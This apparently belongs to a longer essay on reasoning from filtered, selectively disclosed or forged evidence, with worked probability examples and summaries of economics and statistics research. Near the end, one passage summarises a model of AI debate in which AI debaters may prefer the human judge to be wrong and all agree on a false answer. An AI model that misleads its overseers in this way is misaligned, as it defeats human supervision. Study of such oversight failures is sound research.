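Each row of the table passes the test that Prisoner A failed, because the two possible answers, weighted by how often each door opens, average 1/3. A's mistake was to foresee that his estimate would rise whichever name he heard. The player can also foresee the dilation, and it seems absurd that information should make an agent less certain whatever it turns out to be. But looking at the two ranges separately leaves out how they are connected. The top of the range, 1/2, comes from the host with q = 1 if door 3 opens and from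 the host with q = 0 if door 2 opens, so no single host could produce 1/2 in both cases.

Gong and Meng use the same point to criticise two rival rules that give narrower answers. *Dempster's rule* divides the highest possible probability that the car is behind door 1 and the host opens door 3 by the highest possible probability that he opens door 3, which gives 1/3 divided by 2/3, or 1/2. The *geometric rule* uses the lowest possible probabilities instead and gives 0. Each rule gives the same answer if the host opens door 2, but for that answer to be right in both cases, the host would have to favour both doors or neither.

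Such a rule can cost the player money. Before the host opens a door, the player gives door 1 probability 1/3, and so will accept 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the car is there. Whichever door the host opens, Dempster's rule then raises the probability to 1/2, so the player will buy the ticket back for 45 cents and lose 5 cents on every show. Gong and Meng prove that the generalised Bayes rule never leads to a sure loss of this kind.

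The drawback of the generalised Bayes rule is that an agent using it can't learn from complete ignorance. If a claim's probability could be anything from 0 to 1, that range stays the same after any report that definitely had some chance of arriving. Dempster's rule sometimes narrows the range, but not always for good reasons. Suppose a boxer is about to fight a wrestler, and the agent has no idea who will win. Someone also tosses a fair coin. A witness to both then says that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. Dempster's rule narrows the boxer's chance of winning to exactly 1/2, and would have done the same if the witness had said the opposite. The generalised Bayes rule leaves the boxer's chance anywhere from 0 to 1 and dilates the coin's chance of heads from 1/2 to the same range.

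### Conservative updating

In *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* (2004), de Cooman and Zaffalon apply this approach to missing information in general. They assume only that the agent knows which reports are possible in which states. Suppose a disease affects 1% of people and a perfect test detects it, but a patient's result is missing. Naive conditioning leaves the probability of disease at 1%. But if only positive results go missing, the patient must be ill, and if only negative results go missing, the patient must be healthy. If the agent knows nothing about how results go missing, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

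Their *conservative updating rule* deals with missing clues in a diagnosis. It fills in the gaps in every possible way, calculates the probability of the disease for each, and reports the lowest and the highest. Suppose an abnormal X-ray means a 60% chance of cancer for smokers and 20% for non-smokers, and the patient's record doesn't mention smoking. The rule gives a range from 20% to 60%. If the two figures were 80% and 55%, the doctor could conclude that cancer was more likely than not without knowing why the record has a gap. (This assumes that the gap depends on the clues themselves. If it could also depend directly on whether the patient has cancer, the range would be from 0 to 1.)

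De Cooman and Zaffalon are equally cautious about decisions. They say a player strictly prefers switching only if it has the higher expected payoff for every possible q. After door 3 opens, door 2 has a probability between 1/2 and 1, so switching is never worse than staying. But it is no better if q is 1, so they call the two options incomparable. They add that the player would switch for any payment, however small. Their rule seems more cautious than the problem requires, since switching is better for every q except 1 and no worse in that case.

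Their caution makes more sense if the host may also leave both of the other doors shut. He might then open a door only when the player has picked the car, or only when the player hasn't. The probability that the car is behind door 1 could be anything from 0 to 1, and the player has no reason to prefer either switching or staying.

The obvious complaint about the rule is that its ranges are often too wide to be useful. *Updating with incomplete observations*, a related paper, argues that a system using the rule can suspend judgement when it knows too little and still give a definite answer when the evidence is strong enough.

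A more specific answer also can't contradict the range. According to de Cooman and Zaffalon, anything the agent later learns about how the gaps arose will only narrow the set of diagnoses the rule left open.

Zaffalon and Miranda accept part of the complaint, that the 2004 rule makes the agent assume complete ignorance even when it knows that some of the gaps are harmless. Their *conservative inference rule* splits the process in two, treating one part as CAR and the other as unknown, and considers every way of filling in the missing values only for the unknown part. In one of their examples, a doctor has two of seven clues about lung cancer. The five missing yes-or-no answers could be filled in 32 ways. If three of them are missing at random, the doctor needs to check only the four combinations of the other two.

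Even with a narrower range, an agent that has to act needs a further decision rule if no option is best throughout the range.

### Preparing for the worst quizmaster

Van Ommen and colleagues look for a single answer that is safe whatever the protocol. They imagine a game between a quizmaster and a contestant:

1. Chance picks the state, with known probabilities, and only the quizmaster sees it.
2. The quizmaster picks a report that is true in that state.
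3. The contestant sees the report and gives a probability for each state.
4. The contestant pays a penalty, or *loss*, that depends on these probabilities and the true state.

The quizmaster tries to maximize the expected loss, and the contestant tries to minimize it. Under *logarithmic loss*, the contestant's loss is −log Q, where Q is the probability they assigned to the true state. For this and many other losses, both players have a best strategy, and neither can do better by switching while the other keeps to theirs.

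Under logarithmic loss, the quizmaster's best strategy satisfies a condition called *reverse CAR*, which means that a state has the same probability after every report he uses that includes it. These shared probabilities add up to 1 over the states in each report he uses, and to at most 1 over the states in any report he never uses. CAR, by contrast, makes a report equally likely in every state it includes.

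These conditions solve the die example, in which the only possible reports are {1, 2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. By symmetry, each report has probability 1/2. A 1 has prior probability 1/6 and always leads to the first report, so its probability after that report is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. The same goes for a 2. The remaining 1/3 is split equally between 3 and 4, so the contestant's answer to {1, 2, 3, 4} is 1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6.

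The cautious answer gives a 3 probability 1/6 after either report, so the contestant's loss doesn't depend on which report the quizmaster chooses. The expected loss is about 1.92, using base-2 logarithms. Naive conditioning gives each of the four numbers probability 1/4 and always loses exactly 2, so it does worse on average than the cautious answer against every possible quizmaster. In Monty Hall, the cautious method gives the player's door probability 1/3 and the other closed door 2/3.

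The quizmaster's best strategy sometimes leaves one report unused. Suppose the car is behind one of four doors in a row, with probabilities 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5, and the quizmaster must leave two neighbouring doors closed. He does best if he never leaves the middle pair closed. The reverse-CAR numbers for doors 1 to 4 are 1/2, 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3, so those for the middle pair add up to only 5/6. If the contestant faces the middle pair anyway, any answer that gives door 2 at least 1/2 and door 3 at least 1/3 is safe.

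### When the answer depends on the loss

An ordinary probability is useful partly because an agent can calculate it without knowing what decision it will inform. The worst-case answer can depend on the decision. Van Ommen and colleagues show this by splitting one of Monty Hall's doors in two. Doors 1 and 2 hide the car with probability 1/3 each, and doors 3 and 4 with probability 1/6 each. The quizmaster leaves closed either doors 1 and 2 or doors 2, 3 and 4. Under logarithmic loss, the worst-case answer gives door 2 a probability of 1/3 whichever set stays closed. Under squared error (Brier loss), it gives door 2 about 38% if doors 1 and 2 stay closed and about 28% if doors 2, 3 and 4 do.

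The difference arises because logarithmic loss depends only on the probability given to the true door, while squared error also depends on how the contestant spreads the rest over the wrong doors. If the car is behind door 2, spreading the rest over doors 3 and 4 gives a lower squared error than putting it all on door 1. The contestant can therefore give door 2 less probability when three doors are closed.

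For some sets of reports, the quizmaster's best strategy is the same under every loss that treats the states alike and meets some technical conditions. This holds if every report leaves exactly two states, or if every report rules out exactly one. It also holds if the reports form a *matroid*, meaning that for any two reports, any state found only in the first can be replaced with some state found only in the second to give another possible report. If the reports can't be split into unrelated groups and none is contained in another, these are the only such cases. For any other set of reports meeting those two conditions, the best strategies under logarithmic loss and squared error differ for some prior.

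Monty Hall qualifies on both counts, which helps explain why people can discuss its probabilities without mentioning a loss. Logarithmic loss is especially relevant even when the reports don't qualify, because a gambler who plays repeatedly, spreads all of the money over the possible states and reinvests the winnings should use the logarithmic answer whatever the odds.

The usual objection is that this method is needlessly pessimistic. Van Ommen and colleagues agree that hardly any source tries to be as uninformative as possible. Newspaper publishers want to sell copies, and many processes have no aims. They reply that the quizmaster is a device for finding an answer with a guarantee, and that any other answer risks a higher expected loss. A Bayesian with a particular prior over protocols would also give their answer. In Monty Hall, many Bayesians would have chosen that prior anyway.

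The reply is convincing for a single report, but less convincing for a long series. Suppose the person with the die always says {1, 2, 3, 4} when it shows a 3 or a 4. A contestant who learned this from earlier rounds could reduce the expected loss from 1.92 to 1.67, but one who kept preparing for the worst would not.

### Plans that change when the report arrives

The contestant in this game plans an answer to every report in advance. A contestant who waits for the report, updates the whole set of distributions and then chooses the answer with the smallest worst-case expected loss may answer differently. In Monty Hall under logarithmic loss, the advance plan gives door 1 probability 1/3. Once door 3 is open, door 1's probability has dilated to the range from 0 to 1/2, and the answer with the smallest worst-case expected loss is 1/2.

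Grünwald and Halpern (2008), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, give an example in which the change of mind alters a decision. In a weather version of it, the probability of rain tomorrow is 2/3, and a light that may or may not be related to rain will show red or green. The agent has to predict "rain" or "dry" and wants to avoid being wrong. Before it sees the light, its best worst-case plan is to predict rain whatever the colour, which is wrong a third of the time. After it sees red, the probability of rain could be anything from 0 to 1, so the best worst-case choice is to toss a coin, and the same is true if it sees green. This is an example of *time inconsistency*, because the agent can foresee that it will abandon its plan and then be wrong half the time instead of a third.

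The problem arises because dilation leaves out the connection between the probability of rain after a red light and the probability after a green one. It might never rain after red, or never after green, but both can't be true if the overall probability of rain is 2/3. An agent that plans ahead takes this into account, but one that considers only the colour it has seen prepares for the worst whichever colour appears, even though the two worst cases can't both be true.

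Grünwald and Halpern explain the two choices as the best strategies in two different games against a bookie. In the first, the bookie chooses a distribution from the set before the report arrives, and the original plan is best both before and after the report. In the second, he chooses after seeing the report, and updating every distribution is best at both times. In this second game, the report may help him more than it helps the agent, so the agent can be worse off for having seen it. An agent therefore needs to decide which kind of bookie it is guarding against. The first game is the better model for a host's habits or a light's wiring, because these are normally settled before the report arrives.

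They also identify cases in which the conflict disappears. The plan and the later choice can agree if the set contains every combination of a possible probability for each report and a possible distribution after it. Some best plan ignores the report if, for every possible distribution of the state, the agent can't rule out that the state is independent of the report. The rain forecast meets this second condition, but Monty Hall doesn't, because a door that the host has opened can't hide the car. If the player only wants to win the car, switching is the best plan and remains a best choice after the door opens, although tossing a coin then has an equally good worst case.

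### Counting the branches that did not happen

An agent could avoid time inconsistency by writing down a complete plan at the start and never reconsidering it. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that the AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, avoids it with an updating rule instead. For each distribution in its set, the agent keeps the probabilities of the outcomes compatible with the report, without rescaling them separately. For each distribution, it also records a constant equal to the expected payoff from the outcomes the report ruled out, given what the agent would have done there. It then chooses the option with the highest worst-case total expected payoff, including the constant.

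Suppose the agent in the weather example earns 1 for a correct prediction and sees a red light. Let h be the unknown probability of a red light followed by rain, and d the probability of a red light followed by a dry day. The agent would have predicted rain after a green light, which has an expected payoff of 2/3 − h. This is the constant. The totals are:

| Choice after red | Total payoff | Worst case |
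|---|---|---|
| Predict rain | h + (2/3 − h) | 2/3 |
| Predict dry | d + (2/3 − h) | 0 |
| Toss a coin | (h + d)/2 + (2/3 − h) | 1/3 |

The worst case for the last two is a light that shows red exactly when it will rain, which makes h 2/3 and d 0. Predicting rain has the best worst case, as it did before the light came on, so the agent keeps its plan. If h is high, predicting rain does well after red and badly after green, and the constant makes the gain and the loss cancel out.

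A critic can object that this mixes up beliefs and goals. What the agent carries forward depends on its payoffs and on what it would have done in a situation that never arose, so two agents with the same evidence and different goals will update differently. This dependence matters only when the agent has more than one distribution, which partly answers the objection. If the agent has a single distribution, the constant adds the same amount to every option, and the agent chooses exactly as it would after ordinary conditioning. If it has several, the constant differs between them, and without it the agent can't keep track of which possibilities belong together.

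The method also assumes that the distribution doesn't change in response to the report. An agent worried that an opponent might choose the distribution after the report can add the missing combinations to its set, including worlds in which it never rains after either colour. Planning and updating then lead to the same decisions again, but the agent has given up its knowledge that the probability of rain is 2/3.

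## Reports from someone who wants to persuade

The quizmaster in the worst-case game wants the contestant to know as little as possible. Most real sources want something more specific, such as a sale, a vote or a conviction. A listener who knows the goal of the *sender* (the person or system that chooses which reports arrive) can often work out which facts the sender would leave out, even without knowing the protocol. Suppose for now that senders can't forge anything and can only choose which true facts to show.

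### A clever arguer and a coin

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The buyer can't look at the box. The arguer points out that it has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to have a blue stamp. The arguer's report is *filtered evidence*. It is true, but the arguer passes it on because it favours a particular conclusion. If the buyer takes each fact the arguer mentions at face value, and the box has enough features to choose from, the arguer can make the buyer believe almost anything. Like Hutchison, Yudkowsky concludes that the buyer should condition on the fact that the arguer mentioned the stamp.

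Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, gives a numerical version of another of Yudkowsky's examples. A coin lands on one side two times in three, and that side is equally likely to be heads or tails. Someone tosses it ten times and truthfully says that the 4th, 6th and 9th tosses came up heads. If the speaker would have reported those three tosses however they landed, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, which brings the probability to 89%. If the speaker mentions every head and nothing else, the other seven tosses were tails, and the probability is 6%.

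Suppose that the coin either lands heads two times in three or is fair, and that the sender wants the listener to think it is biased. The sender tosses it ten times, gets six heads and four tails, and shows only the heads. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin is biased by 2/3 ÷ 1/2 = 4/3, so a naive listener multiplies them by (4/3)⁶, or about 5.6. A listener who knows that there were ten tosses, and that the sender would have shown any other heads, can infer that the other four were tails. Each tail multiplies the odds by 1/3 ÷ 1/2 = 2/3, so the correct ratio is (4/3)⁶ × (2/3)⁴, or about 1.1.

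The same six heads can also mean other things:

| What the sender did | Likelihood ratio, biased coin against fair |
|---|---|
| Picked six tosses in advance and showed them | 5.6 |
| Tossed ten times and showed every head | 1.1 |
| Tossed ten times and showed six, heads first | 2.1 |
| Tossed 100 times and showed six, heads first | 1.0 |

In the third row, a listener who sees six heads learns only that there were at least six, which has probability 79% with the biased coin and 38% with the fair one. In the last row, either coin is almost certain to produce at least six heads. The ratio is exactly 1 if the sender shows every head and the listener doesn't know the number of tosses, N, but has a prior for it proportional to 1/N.

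A listener who is wrong about the sender can reach badly wrong conclusions. Davis points out that a coin that lands heads 99% of the time will still produce about 100 tails in 10,000 tosses. If the listener wrongly trusts the sender to be impartial, the sender could use those tails to make the coin look heavily biased towards tails. Comparing several sources can expose one biased sender, but it doesn't help if they all avoid the same awkward facts. Davis therefore writes that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind", and suggests that people who have to filter what they say should let listeners know how they do it.

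The idea of filtering is also easy to abuse as an excuse to dismiss any unwelcome argument. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* warns that someone annoyed by an argument probably already knows the best arguments for their own side. Hearing the other side's case gives that person no reason to expect further facts in their own favour, so the unwelcome facts should still count as evidence.

### Why silence can reveal everything

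A sender who can prove what they know may be unable to hide anything from a sceptical listener. Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. Each seller has a certificate that proves the quality, and can show it or say nothing. Buyers pay the quality they expect. If no seller shows a certificate, buyers pay the average of 5.5, and any seller with a quality of 6 or more would do better to show theirs. Once those sellers do, silence is a worse sign than before:

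| Qualities that could explain silence | Price after silence | Sellers who now gain by showing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 6 to 10 |
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

In the end, only a seller with a quality of 1 has no reason to speak, so buyers take silence to mean the quality is 1. Economists call this *unravelling*.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a general version, and credits the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. Milgrom's salesman earns a commission on what he sells and may report anything true, however vague. He could always reveal everything, so he never makes a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than the full facts would. The buyer's estimate is therefore never too low. But a buyer who updates correctly can't overestimate on average, just as Prisoner A couldn't expect his chances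 to rise whatever the warden said. So the estimate is never too high either, and must match what the full facts support. For example, if the salesman says that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer should suspect that it only just meets it.

The argument assumes that the buyer knows the salesman's interests and can tell when the salesman is withholding information. Milgrom notes that the second assumption amounts to assuming that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". The buyer doesn't need to know the salesman's protocol in advance.

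### When silence has an innocent explanation

Company managers often keep quiet about things like earnings forecasts, even when publishing them would not change the firm's future earnings. One explanation, from *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985), is that investors can't be sure the manager has a forecast to publish.

In the certificate example, suppose that half of all sellers have no certificate, whatever their product's quality. Out of 200 sellers, 100 must stay silent, and their average quality is 5.5. If the 40 sellers who can prove a quality of 1 to 4 join them, the average among silent sellers is about 4.6. Sellers who can prove a 4 then prefer to stay silent, and sellers who can prove a 5 prefer to speak, so unravelling stops there. If only one seller in ten lacks a certificate, silent sellers get a price of about 2.9, and only sellers who can prove a 1 or a 2 hide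 it.

Buyers in this market still pay the right price on average. But they can't tell a seller who is hiding a bad certificate from one who has no certificate, so a seller with an excellent product and no certificate is underpaid. To interpret silence, buyers also need to know how many sellers lack certificates, which they didn't need to know under unravelling.

People don't always draw the right conclusion from silence, even when it has no innocent explanation. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a simple laboratory game in which a sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to respond, and they were right on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Unravelling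 requires receivers to keep lowering their estimate of silent senders as the better ones disclose, so it stops early if receivers are too generous.

### Showing a few items out of many

A sender often can't reveal everything, because a newspaper has a limited number of pages and an advertisement lasts half a minute. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N pieces of data. In one equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing alone), the salesman shows the k most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. The buyer is as sceptical as before, but no longer learns everything.

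Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested this with 414 students at Columbia University and New York University. An urn was equally likely to be red or yellow. It contained balls marked A, B, C or D, in these proportions:

| Urn | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Yellow | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

The sender saw the urn's colour and N balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver up to K of them. The receiver then stated a probability that the urn was red. Receivers earned more for accurate answers, while senders earned more when the receiver stated a higher probability, whatever the urn's colour. Everyone knew K and N. Each student played 30 rounds under one of six combinations of K and N, and the analysis uses the last 15.

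Senders who could show every ball they had drawn often hid the bad ones. They showed 66% of their balls when they had drawn one, and 63% when they had drawn three. Senders with 10 or 50 balls to choose from showed at least 95% of the number allowed, and mostly chose their best balls.

Receivers allowed for this, but not enough. When the sender had drawn one ball and it was an A, receivers put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average, which is correct if senders always show an A when they draw one. When the sender had picked the A from 50 balls, receivers put the chance at 64%. The correct answer would be about 50% if every sender showed their best ball, because 50 draws from either urn would almost always include at least one A.

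The next table shows the correlation between the urn's colour and the probability that the receiver stated, which measures how much information got through. A correlation of 1 would mean that receivers always learned the colour, and 0 that they learned nothing. The middle column shows the correlation receivers could have achieved by responding perfectly to senders' actual behaviour.

| Balls shown | Predicted | Possible, given what senders did | Achieved |
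|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 of 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 of 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

Letting the sender choose can help the receiver, since the theory predicts that three balls picked from ten are more informative than three picked from three. A sender with a red urn can find three As among ten balls about 90% of the time, but a sender with a yellow urn can do so only 7% of the time, so three As are strong evidence of a red urn. With 50 balls, the sender with the yellow urn can find three As 89% of the time, so three As are very weak evidence.

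Senders revealed far more information than predicted when they had 50 balls to choose from. Farina and colleagues attribute this to a minority of "deception averse" senders, who showed their best balls when the urn was red but held them back when it was yellow. When senders showed three of 50 balls, about 17% behaved this way, earning about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for those who always showed their best balls. Much of the information receivers got therefore depended on a reluctance to deceive that a professional persuader may not share.

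Receivers overestimated the chance of a red urn in all six versions of the game, even though they saw the urn, the full set of balls and their own earnings after each round. When senders could have shown everything but showed nothing, receivers' estimates were too high by about 10 to 15 percentage points. When senders filled every place by choosing from a larger set of balls, the estimates were too high by about 5 to 12 points. The two errors were similar in size, but selection caused more of the total error because it happened far more often than silence. The pattern fits a mix of receivers, some who understand the sender's strategy and others who take what they see at face value, an error known as *selection neglect*.

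This limits what mandatory disclosure can achieve. A rule that makes senders show exactly K items hardly matters when they already show their K best. Letting the receiver see more items always helps in theory. Giving the sender fewer items to choose from can help or harm, as the comparison between three of three and three of ten shows. The experiment also made the receivers' task easier than it usually is in practice by telling them how many balls the sender had drawn. Newspaper readers, for example, rarely know how many stories the editor rejected.

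### Weak arguments that backfire

A fact that seems to favour a claim can be strong evidence against it when it is the best the sender can offer. Suppose a sender in the urn experiment draws ten balls, can show one, and shows a B. Red urns contain slightly more Bs than yellow ones, so a naive receiver would treat the B as favouring red by 1.25 to 1. But a sender who had an A would have shown it. Ten balls from a red urn include a B and no A only about 0.25% of the time, compared with 32% for a yellow urn. The B therefore favours yellow by about 127 to 1, and the receiver's probability of a red urn should fall from 50% to less than 1%.

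One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that a buyer should become more doubtful as soon as the clever arguer starts speaking, to compensate in advance for the biased case. Yudkowsky replied that the buyer's confidence should instead rise with each point, because each new point rules out the possibility that the arguer had only the earlier ones. It should drop when the arguer stops, because this rules out the possibility that more points were coming.

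For example, suppose there are four possible signs of a diamond. Each appears with probability 2/3 on a box with a diamond and 1/3 on an empty box, independently of the others. The arguer mentions every sign the box has, in random order, and the buyer starts with a 50% credence that the box has a diamond.

| Points made so far | Probability while the arguer may continue | Probability if the arguer has finished |
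|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6% |
| 1 | 55% | 20% |
| 2 | 69% | 50% |
| 3 | 84% | 80% |
| 4 | 94% | 94% |

If the arguer has nothing to add after two good points, the buyer should return to their starting confidence, because two signs out of four are equally likely either way. If lightning interrupts the arguer just after the second point, the buyer should stay at 69%, because the interruption has nothing to do with how many signs were left. Real arguers also tend to begin with their best points, so a weak opening can lower the buyer's confidence straight away.

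This reasoning assumes that we know which side the arguer is on and that the arguer is competent. If buyers treat a bad argument for one box as evidence for the other, the second box's owner can pay someone to argue badly for the first. And if the arguer may have missed better arguments, a poor case is much weaker evidence that none exist.

### Choosing the test instead of the evidence

In all these examples, the sender sees the evidence before deciding what to show. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who chooses the protocol in advance and must stick to it. Its example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which tests to run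 and which witnesses to call, and the law requires him to report the full outcome.

If he investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. His best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, this gives:

| Defendants | Points to guilt | Points to innocence |
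|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent | 30 | 40 |

When the investigation points to guilt, the defendant is guilty with probability exactly 50%, and the judge convicts. She therefore convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximize convictions.

The judge updates correctly. Her probability of guilt is 50% in 60 cases and 0% in the other 40, which averages to the original 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender can design an investigation to produce any set of final probabilities, as long as they average to the prior. The prosecutor does best by making the judge certain of innocence when she acquits and only just willing to convict when she convicts. If the prior is p and she convicts at a probability of t or more, with p below t, he can get a conviction with probability p/t.

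The judge gains nothing from the investigation. She acquits 40 innocent defendants and convicts 30 guilty ones, so she is right 70% of the time, just as she would have been if she had acquitted everyone. A fully revealing investigation would have made her right every time. So an agent can know the protocol, update on it perfectly and still be no better off, because the sender chooses how much the report reveals.

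The result depends on the prosecutor being unable to hide or distort the outcome. If he could secretly repeat the tests until one pointed to guilt, he would be like the drug company that publishes only its last trial, and the judge should give his report less weight. If he already knew the truth and could prove it, unravelling would work against him, because the judge would take anything less than proof of guilt as a sign of innocence.

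### Whether opposed senders solve the problem

Courts hear two sides on the theory that each will present what the other leaves out. In the coin example, suppose an opponent shows the four tails that the first sender left out. A listener who takes both reports at face value multiplies 5.6 by (2/3)⁴ and gets 1.1, which is correct. The listener doesn't need to know what either sender wanted or how many tosses there were.

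*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when this kind of competition works. One sender may be enough, as in unravelling, if the listener is sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and what the senders want, but without that sophistication or knowledge, even competition isn't enough in general. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica's description of the same paper, all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, at least one sender wants the listener to know it. Two companies that sell similar products may not meet this condition, since neither wants to reveal a danger that both products share.

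Competition also doesn't remove limits on how much each side can show. Suppose someone tosses the coin 100 times, and each side has room to show three tosses. One side will almost certainly show three heads and the other three tails, whether the coin is fair or biased. A naive listener would count this as evidence for the fair coin, by about 1.4 to 1, but it favours neither. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* adds that two clever arguers may be almost as good as one curious investigator when there are only two boxes, but many real problems have more than two sides.

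### AI debaters and a judge who neglects selection

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, so that people could supervise systems that know more than they do. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models such a debate with a judge who ignores how the debaters select their evidence. The question under debate has two possible answers, and every debater knows which is true.

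1. The debaters choose answers one at a time, and each sees the earlier choices.
2. If they all agree, the judge has to accept their answer.
3. If they disagree, each debater presents a piece of evidence for its own answer in every round. A debater can always find some, whether or not its answer is true.
4. The judge adds up the evidence at face value and picks the answer with the higher score. Each piece adds 1 to the logarithm of the odds if it supports the false answer, and 1 + λ if it supports the true one.

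One debater, picked at random from those who gave the winning answer, earns a reward of 1. Each debater also cares slightly about whether the judge is right, by an amount ε that is negative if it prefers the judge to be wrong. Both λ and ε are small, the debate is long enough to outweigh the judge's prior, and every debater correctly predicts how the later ones will respond. The outcome depends on whether the number of debaters is even or odd:

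| | Even number | Odd number |
|---|---|---|
| True answer slightly easier to support, debaters slightly prefer the judge to be wrong | All give the true answer | All give the false answer |
| False answer slightly easier to support, debaters slightly prefer the judge to be right | All give the false answer | All give the true answer |

Because λ is so small, the answer with more supporters always wins, and the quality of the evidence matters only in a tie. With four debaters and a true answer that is slightly easier to support, the true answer needs two supporters to win and the false one needs three. If the choice comes down to the last debater, it would rather be one of two winners than one of three, because that gives it a better chance of the reward. The earlier debaters foresee this, so all of them give the true answer. With three debaters, a tie is impossible and either answer needs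 two supporters, so the debaters' slight preference for misleading the judge decides the outcome.

In all four cases the debaters agree from the start, so the judge never hears any evidence. Their answer depends on how they predict a naive judge would respond if they did debate. Two debaters, the usual number, give the true answer in the first row of the table and the false one in the second, even though the debaters in the second row would prefer the judge to be right.

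The model shows that competition alone doesn't protect a judge who neglects selection, but its assumptions are too strong for a designer to rely on it when choosing the number of debaters. The designer would need to know the signs of both λ and ε, and Sornwanee concludes that the right number depends on the debaters and the problem. The model also assumes that every piece of evidence for an answer is equally strong and that the judge makes no allowance for selection, whereas the receivers in the urn experiment made some.

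## Observations that may be forged or planted

The senders in the last few examples could hide facts but couldn't invent them. But someone may have planted an email, web page or sensor reading regardless of the truth. An agent that allows for this has to add, for each state, the probability that the report arises honestly and the probability that someone plants it.

Suppose a laboratory always reports a positive result if a claim is true, and does so one time in 1,000 if it is false. A positive result then favours the claim by 1,000 to 1. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance that a forger controls the channel and sends a positive result whether or not the claim is true. A positive result is still certain if the claim is true, but its probability if the claim is false rises to 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01, or 0.01099. The likelihood ratio falls to 1/0.01099, or about 91. For a claim with a prior probability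 of 1 in 1,000, a positive result raises the probability to about 8%, compared with about 50% if forgery were impossible.

Even if the laboratory made a false report only one time in a million, the ratio would stay just under 100, because nearly all false positives would come from the forger.

Repeating the test has the same limit if every result comes through the same channel, since a forger who controls it can send two positive results as easily as one. Separate channels are different, provided that a forger who controls one is no more likely to control another:

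| Positive results | Ratio, all through one channel | Ratio, each through a separate channel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 91 |
| 2 | just under 100 | about 8,300 |
| 3 | just under 100 | about 750,000 |

The cap also depends on what a forger would want to send. Let ε be the chance that a forger controls the channel, a the probability that an honest channel sends the report if the claim is true, and p the probability that a forger sends it. The likelihood ratio can't exceed

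1 + (1 − ε)a / (εp)

The cap is 100 when ε is 1% and a and p are both 1. If a forger would send this report only one time in ten (p = 0.1), the cap rises to 991, and the first result from the original laboratory has a likelihood ratio of about 500 to 1.

### Agreement that is too good to be true

If honest reports often disagree, unanimous ones can start to look suspicious. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, work out an example with police line-ups. A witness picks out the suspect 52% of the time if he is guilty and about 13% of the time if he is innocent. But there is a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, in which case each witness picks him 90% of the time either way. With a prior probability of guilt of 50%, the results are:

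| Witnesses, all picking the suspect | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79% |
| 3 | 94% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 59% |

No number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Ten honest witnesses would all pick a guilty man only about 0.14% of the time, while ten witnesses at a biased line-up would agree about 35% of the time. In the formula for the cap, a shrinks much faster than p with each extra witness. Gunn and colleagues compare this with a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which the court acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to condemn him.

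The calculation assumes that a bias affects every witness or none. If the police ran a separate line-up for each witness, and each line-up had an independent 1% chance of bias, every further identification would make guilt more likely.

### When part of the data is planted

Statisticians study a related problem in which an adversary supplies a fixed share of a large data set. In *Huber's contamination model*, each data point comes from the distribution of interest with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise from a distribution the adversary chose. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) also describes a stronger adversary who inspects the data before replacing a share ε of it.

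Suppose many thermometers measure the temperature of a room, and someone has tampered with 10% of them. The genuine readings follow a bell curve around the true temperature, with a standard deviation of 1 degree. If the false readings are all 1,000 degrees too high, the average is 100 degrees too high. The median, or middle reading, is only about 0.14 degrees too high, because it sits above 55.6% of the genuine readings instead of 50%. No other choice of false readings would move the median further from the true temperature.

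| Share of false readings | Largest error of the median, with unlimited data |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 degrees |
| 10% | 0.14 degrees |
| 20% | 0.32 degrees |
| 40% | 0.97 degrees |
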